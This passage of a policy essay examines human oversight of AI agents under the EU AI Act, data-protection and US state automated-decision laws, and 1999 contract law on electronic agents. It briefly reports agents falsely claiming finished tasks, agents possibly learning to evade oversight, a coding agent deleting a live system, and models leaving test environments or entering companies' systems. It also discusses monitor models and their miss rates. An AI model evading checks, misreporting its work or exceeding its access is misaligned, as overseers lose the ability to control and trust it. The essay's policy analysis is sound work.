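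The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it well enough to notice when something goes wrong. For a program that scores applications, the provider can report how accurate the scores were in tests. An agent chooses its own sequence of steps, so past results are less useful for predicting how it will handle the next task. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's documentation should cover its level of autonomy, whether it keeps learning, and the consequences of acting and of not acting. Deployers may struggle to get this information. The paper cites an index of 30 agent products in which fewer than 20 percent of developers disclosed formal safety policies and fewer than 10 percent reported external safety evaluations.

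The overseer must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a modest requirement, since trained physicians who knew that AI makes mistakes still followed its bad advice. The Act singles out systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, which shows that its drafters had assistive systems in mind. With an agent, oversight is more likely to fail because nobody reviews its actions at all.

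A non-binding guide by Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), proposes a more demanding measure, a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces wrong outputs. The provider would build the mode into the system, and the deployer would record whether its staff catch the errors. For example, a doctor might be shown an unsuitable insulin dose and have to reject it and enter the right one. AESIA would limit this mode to test environments, because a planted error could cause harm in live use. However, people who know they are being tested probably check more carefully than they will six months into live use.

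The overseer must also be able to interpret the output correctly. AESIA suggests explaining what would have changed the result, for example that a rejected applicant might have passed with one more year of experience. This works for a single score, but an agent's output is a chain of actions, and the agent may have rejected the applicant because it misread a date on a CV twelve steps earlier.

The overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all. A recruiter can reorder a ranking before anyone else sees it, but cannot take back an email the system has already sent. Whether a person can override an agent therefore depends on when they can intervene.

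Finally, the overseer must be able to stop the system, through a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state". An automated car has an obvious safe state, standing still on the shoulder. But a recruitment agent stopped partway through its work may have rejected 400 people, invited 50 and left 550 without an answer. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), of the AI governance nonprofit The Future Society, point out in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that an agent that places orders or moves money may have no clearly defined safe state to return to.

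### Oversight without approving every action

None of these abilities requires a person to approve each action in advance. The Act requires prior approval only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for the police and border authorities. Nannini and colleagues conclude that for every other listed use, the provider's risk assessment determines what kind of oversight is necessary. An irreversible action that could do serious harm needs a check beforehand, while a later review may be enough for other actions.

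AESIA takes a stricter view in its guide. It usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system, even when there are many, and it does not particularly recommend reviewing actions afterwards. But it accepts that validating every action is often impossible. Its two examples, an insulin pump and a program that proposes welfare payments, are assistive systems that make one proposal per case for a doctor or official to approve. The advice is harder to apply to an agent that takes dozens of actions per case.

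Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications and its agent takes 20 actions on each, such as opening the file, extracting the work history, checking a qualification, scoring the candidate and drafting an email. A person who spent 30 seconds approving each of the 20,000 actions would need about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. That is ten minutes per application, probably enough time to read it and decide without an agent, so approving every action would remove most of the reason for using one.

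However, most of the 20 actions affect nobody by themselves, and the employer could check the work in other ways. The times below are illustrative.

| Form of oversight | Time needed | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Check every action for 30 seconds | 167 hours | Errors that a bored reviewer approves |
| Confirm each invitation or rejection, at 2 minutes each | 33 hours | Mistakes in earlier steps, such as a misread CV |
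| Review 50 random applications in full, at 10 minutes each | 8 hours | Rare errors |
| Review the 2 percent of actions that software flags, at 3 minutes each | 20 hours | Errors that look routine to the software |
| Compare results between groups of applicants | 1 to 2 hours | Mistakes about individuals |

A random sample will probably include common errors but can easily miss rare ones. If the agent wrongly rejects ten of the 1,000 applicants, a sample of 50 has only about a 40 percent chance of including at least one of those errors. If it wrongly rejects 100, the chance is above 99 percent.

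Comparing outcomes across groups can reveal possible discrimination that a review of individual files would miss. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and the agent invites 60 of the men and 40 of the women. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time, although each rejection might look reasonable to a person reading that file. The gap would not prove discrimination, because the applicants may differ in other ways, but the employer could then investigate why the agent invited fewer women.

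Using software to choose which actions a person sees is the most scalable method and the most disputed. *Article 14 at runtime* (Sirkkavaara, 2026), a post promoting an open-source tool of this kind on a Commission discussion forum, proposes scoring every action and sending the riskiest few to a person, as banks do with card payments. The software would also state how uncertain each score is and keep a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Another forum member, Remy Wehrung, replied that the employer should first have to justify the permissions it gave the agent, and warned that a supervisory program nobody can inspect only moves the opacity elsewhere. Both objections are strong. A biased rejection is especially likely to go unflagged, because it looks like hundreds of others.

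The employer can also restrict the agent's actions. Nannini and colleagues stress that telling a language model not to delete files is not a security control, because the model may not follow the instruction. The software connection should give the agent no way to delete them. The employer could similarly let a recruitment agent draft rejections but not send them, and hold the drafts for two days. Nannini and colleagues suggest suspending only the steps that depend on a held action, so the agent could keep booking interviews. The delay would restore the ability to override a rejection, which is lost once the email is sent.

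If the agent proposed 900 rejections, confirming each of them, reviewing the random sample and comparing the groups would take about 40 hours, a quarter of the time needed to check every action. A person would still review every rejection, which is arguably the purpose of AESIA's advice. It is uncertain whether this would satisfy Article 14, since no authority has yet had to apply the article to such an agent.

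### How people supervise software agents

The best recent figures on how people supervise agents come from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It covered Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, and agents that other companies had built on Claude. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before many actions, but users can let it proceed without asking.

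New users let the agent approve all of its own actions in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent among people who had used it about 750 times. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is the work between a user's instruction and the point where the agent stops. With experience, people seem to move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. In the terms of Article 14, they rely less on prior approval and more on the ability to intervene.

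They also let the agent work longer. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 percent grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupted it. So the agent initiated some of the supervision, which helps only if it recognises when it is uncertain.

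A Claude model classified nearly a million actions by agents on the company's programming interface, based on the text it could see. By its rough estimates, 73 percent appeared to have some human involvement and 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible. The low share of irreversible actions is encouraging, but it covers mostly low-stakes work. About half of that work was in software engineering, where developers can usually restore an earlier version of their code. A hiring decision can't be undone this way once the job has gone to someone else.

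In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93 percent of the agent's requests for approval. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the figure does not prove that users had stopped reading them, but drivers and clinicians tend to stop checking under similar conditions. Anthropic introduced a second AI model that judges the agent's actions in place of the user. In Anthropic's own test on 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, this model missed 17 percent.

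Anthropic concluded that governments should not require people to approve every action, because this adds friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells agents and would benefit from such a policy, though the arithmetic in the recruitment example supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's figures on interruptions do not establish whether watching agents works better than approving each action, because they do not measure whether people intervened when they should have. Measuring that would require deliberately introducing errors, as AESIA describes and the medical researchers did.

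Supervisors also cannot rely on an agent's own reports. Nannini and colleagues describe a test of deployed agents by Shapira and colleagues, in which some agents reported completing a task when the state of the computer system showed that they had not. A person who supervises by reading an agent's summaries may therefore need an independent record of its actions.

### Whether the Act is ready for agents

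The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* gives the official position that agents are not a separate category. The definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model "are sufficient to cover AI agents", so the rules for both apply. The page calls the Commission's thinking on agents "only preliminary" and mentions a tender for work on evaluating their safety.

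Gardhouse and Oueslati agree that the Act applies to agents in principle. They think it falls short in practice on performance, misuse, privacy, fairness and oversight, and several of their examples are hard to dismiss. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, but an agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, with no single correct answer. The Act does not require private employers that use AI in hiring to assess its effects on fundamental rights. The privacy rules suit a dataset that the provider assembles before sale better than an agent that constantly collects new information.

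Amazon's coding agent Kiro illustrated their point about reversibility in December 2025, when it deleted a live system and caused a 13-hour outage in one region of the company's cloud service. A stop button would not have helped, since the deletion was over before anyone could have pressed it. Amazon blamed the broad access rights of the employee using Kiro, which supports the argument that providers and deployers should restrict what an agent can access.

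In September 2026, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test, and Anthropic and OpenAI have reported similar incidents. A Commission spokesperson nonetheless said the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to have a general-purpose model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market. Legal experts told Soares it is unclear how these powers apply to a model still in testing, because the Act is product law and depends on concepts such as "placing on the market".

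The Commission replies that duties to control the most serious risks of advanced models begin with the main training run, well before any sale. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also believes that the AI Office has the powers it needs but lacks resources and political backing. Enforcement so far partly supports this view, since a clearer definition of an agent would not have prevented one reported violation. According to Soares, Brussels has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report on a May incident in which its models left a test environment.

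On 16 November 2026, the Commission's scientific advisers and its ethics group argued in a joint statement that traditional guard rails no longer suffice. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) summarises their request for stronger testing, oversight and safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. The statement does not bind the Commission, but reversibility is a useful criterion that Article 14 lacks, because a system's level of autonomy alone does not show how much time a person has to correct it.

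### Evasion, changing behaviour and long chains

Nannini and colleagues are more specific about where the existing text does not fit agents. They try to work out what a provider would have to do to comply, and in some cases conclude that the provider can't comply. They do not call for a new category of agent.

An agent may learn to avoid oversight. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for completing tasks. If avoiding a check helps to complete a task, training can reward that, and an instruction in the deployed product may not undo what the agent learned. Nannini and colleagues conclude that oversight has to act on the agent from outside, through limits and records that the model cannot change. Otherwise, a recruitment agent could find a way to mark its own cases as "reviewed" and make an apparently compliant system useless.

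The Act also requires a provider to assess a high-risk system again after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Unlike traditional software, an agent with a memory can change its behaviour after sale without anyone installing an update.

Suppose a hiring manager rejects several candidates with career gaps, and the agent stores these decisions in its memory. Over three months it starts to give such candidates lower scores, which mostly hurts parents and people who have been ill. Nobody has updated the software or retrained the model. This adaptation would not count as a modification if the provider had foreseen, tested and documented it. Otherwise the system might need a new assessment, but nobody would know when the change had become large enough to require one.

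Nannini and colleagues propose that providers save versions of the agent's memory, tools and rules at regular intervals, compare its behaviour with the original assessment, and investigate when the difference exceeds a set threshold. They conclude that providers cannot lawfully place a high-risk agent on the market if they cannot trace such changes. Their claim is stronger than Gardhouse and Oueslati's, because the Act would then forbid some agents rather than fail to cover them. It may be a correct reading of the text, but it has little effect at the moment because the high-risk duties do not yet apply.

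The last difficulty is the number of people and companies involved. The Act's transparency duties work well for a chatbot, whose user is also the person affected. When an agent writes to job applicants, calls a background-checking service and passes the result to another company's agent, the people affected may never have dealt with its user. Each company sees only part of the work, so the first agent's provider may not know what the second agent does with the information. The employer who has to oversee the process may have no record of what either agent did.

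When Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, the AI Office had published nothing specifically on agents. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* notes that the final guidelines now include wording directed at agents. Transparency lets an applicant know that a machine is writing, but it does not help the employer stop it. A separate rule in data protection law gives people some rights against purely automated decisions.

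### Late standards and postponed duties

Article 14 does not specify how quickly a stop button must work or how many cases a person should review. The EU expects these details to come from technical standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the matching requirement. A provider may use another method but must then show that it meets the requirement.

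In January 2026 only the standard on quality management had completed its public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment. The standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was still a confidential working draft. Reviewers had requested more than 400 changes to the draft on risk management. To save time, the standards bodies decided that six of the most delayed drafts could go straight to publication after a positive enquiry vote, and set a target of the last quarter of 2026.

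The delay led legislators to postpone the rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the duties for uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It moved those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the Annex III duties would have begun. Its recitals attribute the postponement to the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities, and do not mention agents.

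The same amendment weakened the general duty to train staff. Companies must now support their employees' knowledge of AI but need not guarantee any particular level. The separate requirement that overseers of high-risk systems be competent remains, and it matters more as a result.

The drawbacks of postponing the new duties grow with time because of a grace period. A high-risk system on the market before a cut-off date does not have to meet the duties until its design changes significantly. The European Union has clarified that later units of the same type and model also benefit. This suits a machine whose behaviour stays the same, but a recruitment agent could change its behaviour through memory, keep its design, and remain outside Article 14 for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

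### Neutral wording and the place of path dependence

Unlike the American foot-control requirement, the Act's oversight rule is not tied to one design. Article 14 mentions a stop button "or a similar procedure", and the definition of an AI system does not depend on how the system is built, so the Act covers agents without amendment.

The Act uses words such as "appropriate" and "proportionate", which leave the people who write the standards to decide what oversight of an agent means. A standard can become as hard to abandon as a statute. Auditors will learn to check it, software companies will build products around it, and employers will train staff to follow it. A provider with a better method would have to persuade each of them and prove compliance without the presumption of conformity that comes with following the standard. David called this kind of dependence technical interrelatedness.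 The presumption of conformity has the role here that typing schools had for the QWERTY keyboard.

There are signs that the old assumption could return by this route. Nannini and colleagues found that a draft international guide on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, assumes a bounded system that presents separate outputs to a human reviewer. This fits the program that lists five candidates but not the agent that hires. The guide creates no presumption of conformity under the Act, and the European drafters have said publicly that they recognise the problems agents pose. But most of their drafts were confidential in early 2026, so outsiders could do little to check whether the text reflected this.

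The Act itself is partly path dependent, because its basic concepts come from a product safety framework that also governs toys, radio equipment and pressure vessels. The Commission's guide to that framework, the Blue Guide, has a test for when a software update creates a new product, which assumes that someone makes a change at a particular moment. Nannini and colleagues call the mismatch between this assumption and continuously adapting agents the deepest structural tension in the current rules. Borson and Xu would have expected a regulator to reuse a familiar method, and this one brought advantages, including inspectors, recall powers and a common vocabulary.

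By Liebowitz and Margolis's test, none of this is an uncorrected mistake yet, because the standards are too new and no one has shown that a known alternative would oversee agents better at an acceptable cost. Whether it becomes one depends on what the standards bodies publish before companies start preparing for December 2027. If the standards cover only the review of single outputs, the Commission could adopt its own "common specifications" under the Act. It can also add high-risk uses to Annex III without a new law, but changing the five abilities in Article 14 would require the Parliament and the Council to legislate again.

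## Laws that apply when a machine decides about a person

The AI Act's duties on recruitment and credit systems do not begin until December 2027, but people in the EU have had some protection against automated decisions since May 2018 under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Britain, California and Colorado have since written their own rules. Under all four laws, a company's duties to a person depend partly on how much of the decision a human made.

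American vehicle standards stopped making sense for cars without a driver, but the laws on machine decisions about people apply most clearly when no human takes part. They are hardest to apply when a human signs whatever the machine produces.

### The wording of the four laws

According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, Article 22 of the GDPR applies when a decision about an individual rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

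The "solely" test is much older than the GDPR. A French law of 1978 barred decisions based only on an automated profile of someone's behaviour, and the EU used a similar test in a 1995 directive. The European Commission explained in 1992 that a computer's result can look so objective that a human decision-maker gives it too much weight. This is automation bias, but a ban on solely automated decisions does not cover an official who defers to the computer.

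Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and rewrote Article 22 in 2025. The British version, still titled *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), now treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful.

The rewrite also relaxed the ban, so a British company may now automate most significant decisions if it informs people and lets them give their views, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The lawyer Erskine-Fox calls this a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards" in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not cover earlier decisions.

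California's rule covers technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output without human involvement. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

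An earlier draft of California's rule, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024), also covered tools whose output was "a key factor" in a human's decision. Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* reports that the final version was narrower after Governor Newsom urged caution to avoid stifling the industry. The law firm Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* notes that the change brought California closer to the European focus on fully automated decisions. Businesses must comply with the final rule from 1 January 2027.

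The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) sets the lowest threshold. It covers technology that "materially influences" a decision about matters such as lending, employment, housing or public benefits. The technology's output must be more than a minimal ("non-de minimis") factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. The act excludes incidental, trivial and clerical uses.

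Colorado's 2026 law on automated decision-making technology replaced a 2024 law on high-risk AI that had never taken effect. A senator introduced the bill on 1 May 2026 and the governor signed it on 14 May, according to its official record, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Few companies had organised their work around the old law, so replacing it caused little disruption, but the quick passage left little time for debate.

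The new act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was on hold because xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had sued in April over the earlier law. The state's October draft rules still kept the January date, and the attorney general promised only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The rules were still a draft at the public hearing on 26 October.

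### How the SCHUFA judgment moved the decision

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) addressed the problem of officials who defer to a computer, without any change to the text of Article 22. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is usually called SCHUFA, after Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant the court calls OQ after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. When OQ asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weight of each factor secret.

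SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision. If that was right, neither company owed OQ an explanation of the score under the rules on automated decisions. The lender could say that its own staff had decided, and it did not know how SCHUFA had produced the score.

The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The CJEU held that a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Nobody disputed that software alone produced the score, so treating the score as the decision met the "solely" condition, and the judges did not have to determine how carefully the lender's employee had considered the file.

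According to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* by the law firm Bristows, the judgment also treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so the article protects people who have never invoked it. The CJEU sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden, which, as the law firm Michalsons explains, had to decide whether a German exemption allowed this kind of scoring.

The correction came five and a half years after the GDPR began to apply and 26 months after the German court asked its question, which is quick compared with the American foot-brake rule. It was possible because "decision" is a broad word, whereas NHTSA could not interpret "foot control" to cover a car without one. But a court can correct a rule only when somebody brings the right case, and OQ had to pursue one refused loan through two courts.

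The judgment sets no numerical threshold for "draws strongly," which leaves some uncertainty about which lenders it covers. A lender that follows a score 99 percent of the time is surely covered, but one that follows it 60 percent of the time may not be. SCHUFA responded that its customers usually treat the score as important but not decisive on its own. If that is true, many of them would fall outside the ruling.

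The reasoning applies well to agents. If one company's agent flags applicants in background checks and another company's agent rejects everyone flagged, the first company has arguably made the decision, even though it never deals with the applicants.

### One refused loan under four laws

Suppose a lender refuses Elena a loan. In the first version, a clerk reads her low credit score together with her payslips and bank statements, and sometimes lends to people with low scores. In the second, the clerk has the same documents available but has followed the score in every case for a year. In the third, an AI agent reads the application and refuses it. When Elena objects, the same agent reads her objection and confirms the refusal.

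| Law | Clerk weighs the score | Clerk always follows the score | Agent refuses and answers the appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Not covered | Covered since SCHUFA, so the law must allow an exception | Covered in the same way, and Elena can usually demand a human |
| Britain | Not covered | Probably covered, but allowed with safeguards | Covered, and Elena can demand a human |
| California | Not covered | Probably covered | Covered, and the lender must offer an opt-out or a human appeal |
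| Colorado | Presumed covered, but the lender can dispute it | Covered | Covered, with human review where commercially reasonable |

California's entry applies only if the state's rule covers the lender. The rule lists lending among the decisions it covers, but many real lenders would fall outside it because the state's privacy law exempts much of the data that federal financial privacy law protects. The rule also covers only larger businesses and those that trade heavily in personal data, while Colorado has no such size limit.

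The clerk who always follows the score is hard to classify in Britain and California because the laws there concern what the clerk does. The lender can say that the clerk studied the payslips each time and agreed with the software. This may be true, since people with weak finances tend to have low scores, so perfect agreement is suspicious but proves little by itself. A better test would be to count how often the clerk noticed when the score was wrong.

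The agent is easy to classify under these laws, but they differ on whether Elena must be able to get an answer from a human. In the EU and Britain, the lender breaks the law if the agent's reply is the only answer she can get, unless, in the EU, a national law that authorises the decision provides other safeguards. In California, the lender must either let applicants opt out of the automated process beforehand or offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. If Elena had an opt-out and did not use it, an agent could lawfully answer her complaint.

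Colorado's act requires a human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must consider primary evidence, such as Elena's bank statements, and must not "default to the system output". The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the August draft of the detailed rules, also barred automated decision technology from assisting in the review. The agent's second reply would therefore not count as a review. But if the lender could prove that a human review was not commercially reasonable, Elena might receive only that reply.

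Even a human review may be narrow. In an example from the August draft, software refuses a shopper a store credit card. Under the draft, it is enough for a reviewer to check that the software worked properly, see that the shopper's credit score was below the store's threshold, and confirm the refusal.

### Why a token reviewer pays

If a company's duties end once a human takes part in a decision, the company has a reason to involve a human as cheaply as possible. Suppose a lender refuses 50,000 applications a year. A clerk who spent one minute confirming each refusal would need about 830 hours. If the lender instead admitted that software made the decisions, and one refused applicant in ten asked for a 30-minute review, the reviews would take 2,500 hours. Under a literal reading of "solely", the lender would save money by having a clerk look briefly at every file instead of offering proper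 reviews.

Courts and regulators have tried to prevent this. *Humans in the lead* (2026), by the London Office of Technology and Innovation and the law firm Shoosmiths, rejects "a token gesture" and calls for a prompt review by someone able to judge the case.

Ben Green argued in 2022 that better wording would not be enough to fix policies on government algorithms. He counted more than forty such policies, a figure that Crootof and colleagues cite. Some barred decisions made without a human, some protected officials' discretion to disagree with the algorithm, and others required officials' input to be meaningful. Green objected to all three approaches because they assume that people can spot an algorithm's mistakes, and research suggests that they mostly can't.

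Green had tested this with the computer scientist Yiling Chen in 2019. They asked members of the public to predict whether criminal defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested again before trial, and showed some of them an algorithm's prediction. Those who saw it predicted better than those who did not, but worse than the algorithm alone, and they could not tell when its predictions were accurate. In response to it, they also moved towards higher risk estimates for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants.

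Working officials show similar patterns. In Kentucky, the economist Alex Albright found that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants in the same risk category. In Poland, software sorted unemployed people into groups that determined what help they could receive. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one in 100 cases.

Human review can still help under good conditions. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, when a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow a wrong score than a correct one. They had other information about each family and knew their work well.

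Green's second objection is political. A requirement for human oversight makes a poor algorithm seem acceptable, and it moves the blame from the agency that bought the software to the official who uses it, as in Elish's moral crumple zone. He proposed that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then be able to review the justification, and a democratic body would have to approve it before the agency could use the software.

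Private lenders could hardly submit every scoring tool to a public vote, but the demand for evidence would suit them too. It would be a more reliable way than a definition of "meaningful" to tell Elena's attentive clerk from the one who always follows the score.

Green's findings are also weaker evidence against reviews that people request than against routine approval. In another example from Colorado's August draft, a landlord declines to renew a tenant's lease because software counted old violations of the rental agreement. The tenant sends proof that investigators had cleared them of some of the violations. The tenant has pointed out the error, so the reviewer does not have to look for rare mistakes among thousands of files. This is a better use of a human reviewer than routine approval, but it helps only people who know what went wrong and object.

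### Whether firms can staff the reviews

Colorado's low threshold removes much of the benefit of adding a token human reviewer, but it also brings many more decisions under the law. In comments on the rules, the trade group CCIA (2026) complained that the threshold was significantly lower than California's and asked the state to tighten it.

Colorado has moved some way in that direction. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two tests. Under the first, an output counted unless its effect was trivial or incidental. The second let a company show that independent evidence had played a significantly larger role, and took into account whether the human had relevant expertise, reviewed other information and had authority to change the result. The October draft adopted the second test, which resembles California's definition of human involvement.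 A lender could therefore escape the Colorado law too by employing a clerk who appears to meet these conditions.

Business and consumer groups both criticised the October draft. It kept a presumption that an output influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed the output and the decision was consistent with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer who agrees with an accurate tool triggers the presumption. The objection is fair in the case of Elena's first clerk, but the lender can rebut the presumption with records of what the clerk considered. Consumer groups including EPIC, a privacy organisation, argued that the draft gives companies ways to avoid responsibility.

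Crenshaw also asked for at least 12 months before the duties begin and noted that the state had published no estimate of what they would cost. The imaginary lender's 2,500 hours of reviews would take about one and a half full-time employees, which is affordable for a company of that size. If every rejected applicant asked for a review, the lender would need about 15. That could happen if applicants' own AI agents filed objections automatically. The act also applies to small landlords and charities, which could struggle with far fewer requests.

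Under the August draft, a company that did not provide a review would have to prove that one was not "commercially reasonable", using factors such as its size, the cost and the availability of qualified reviewers. The draft presumed that a review was reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic need, such as housing. A refused personal loan would probably not trigger that presumption. A lender could replace all its loan officers with an agent and then cite the shortage of qualified reviewers as a reason not to provide a review. The final rules could prevent this by excluding shortages that the company created.

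### Rules that never mention agents

The attorney general's questions to the public covered material influence, outside vendors and developers' documentation, but not agents. Nair (2026), in *Colorado's ADMT Act Pre-Rulemaking Asks the Wrong Questions About Autonomous Agents*, had already criticised an earlier set of questions for the same omission. The article appeared on the news site Forkast, and its byline suggests that an AI wrote it. It argues that the act assumes a tool that advises a human, whereas an agent that refuses a loan makes the decision itself, so requiring a human to review that decision is "a category error".

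The criticism is partly right about the draft rules. The presumption of influence applies when "the decision-maker" has reviewed the output or seen data that the software screened. Elena's agent has no separate decision-maker, so the presumption does not fit the most automated case. One of the August tests also listed a decision-maker never viewing the output as evidence against influence. That makes sense if a manager ignored a score, but not if no manager was involved in the decision.

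The act itself defines the technology more broadly, as anything that processes personal data to produce output used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision. An agent that refuses a loan makes such a decision. The August draft also included several examples in which software was the "sole basis" for a decision, such as an insurer's refusal of a claim. These cases need no presumption because the output plainly determined the result.

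When California's privacy agency, the CPPA, removed references to artificial intelligence from its rules, it explained that the rules protect privacy "regardless of the particular technology at issue" and so can still cover AI. A law that depends on the effect of a decision does not become obsolete when a company replaces a scoring program with an agent.

It makes sense for a human to review an agent's decision after the fact, just as appeal judges review decisions they did not make. The practical difficulty is that a later review can restore a loan but not a flat that the landlord has since let to someone else. The August draft addressed part of this problem by requiring companies, where possible, to suspend an adverse outcome while they correct inaccurate data.

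The more serious gap concerns decisions that pass through several companies. The Colorado Department of Law acknowledged in its August notice that the act does not explicitly address companies that rely on software a vendor operates. It asked who should be responsible when a staffing agency runs the tool and an employer follows the result. The department was asking about ordinary vendors, but the same problem arises when one company's agent acts on another's output. In SCHUFA, the CJEU placed Article 22 duties on the company that produced the score. Colorado has to decide for itself, and the act requires the attorney general to adopt rules on disclosure and human review by 1 January 2027.

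## Contract law that provided for electronic agents in 1999

Colorado has not yet decided who is responsible when one company's software acts on the output of another's. American contract law settled a simpler version of that question in 1999, when a typical automated buyer was a carmaker's computer reordering parts. The drafters expected deals with no human on either side, so their rule does not depend on having a human reviewer, supervisor or driver.

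### The 1999 rule

The rule is part of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), written by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. This body, now called the Uniform Law Commission, consists of lawyers, judges and law professors who write model statutes for the states to enact. Gabriel (2000), in *The New United States Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, recalls serving on the drafting committee from its formation in 1997. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted the Act. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also recognises contracts made by electronic agents.

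The drafters wanted only to make electronic records and signatures count wherever the law required paper, and to leave the rest of contract law alone. But websites and ordering systems were already making deals that nobody read, so the drafters had to say whether those deals were contracts.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 defined an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to one, in whole or in part, "without review or action by an individual". An online bookshop that takes and confirms orders by machine fits the definition, and so does an AI model that shops for its user. Two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions", and an electronic agent can also form one with a person. In their comments, the drafters reasoned that the intention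 needed to form a contract comes from programming and using the machine.

A separate section attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. The comments extend this to the acts of the person's electronic agent. The drafters described the agent as a tool and wrote that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results because the tool "has no independent volition of its own".

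The drafters assumed that a program could act only within its preset instructions. But they wrote that, within the life of the Act, artificial intelligence might produce agents able "to act autonomously, and not just automatically", which could learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions. If that happened, they added, "courts may construe the definition of electronic agent accordingly".

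The comment was farsighted but offered little guidance. The definition already covers a program that learns, since it does not refer to preset instructions. The comment does not settle the harder question of whether users should still be responsible for everything such a program does.

### Ten chairs or a hundred

Suppose Tom asks a shopping agent to buy ten folding chairs at $30 each. The agent orders 100 and pays $3,000 with his card. *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (Stern and Greenwood, 2025) gives a similar hypothetical example with self-heating mugs.

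The contract probably binds Tom even though he never saw the order, because the agent was his tool. To get out of it, he needs a rule about mistakes, and the Act's section on errors gives him limited help.

| How the order came to be for 100 | A clerk takes the order | The shop's software takes the order |
|---|---|---|
| Tom enters the wrong number himself | Ordinary law of mistake | Tom can cancel if he had no chance to catch the error |
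| Tom's agent gets the number wrong | Ordinary law of mistake | Ordinary law of mistake |
| The shop skips an agreed check that would have caught the error | Tom can probably cancel | Tom can probably cancel |

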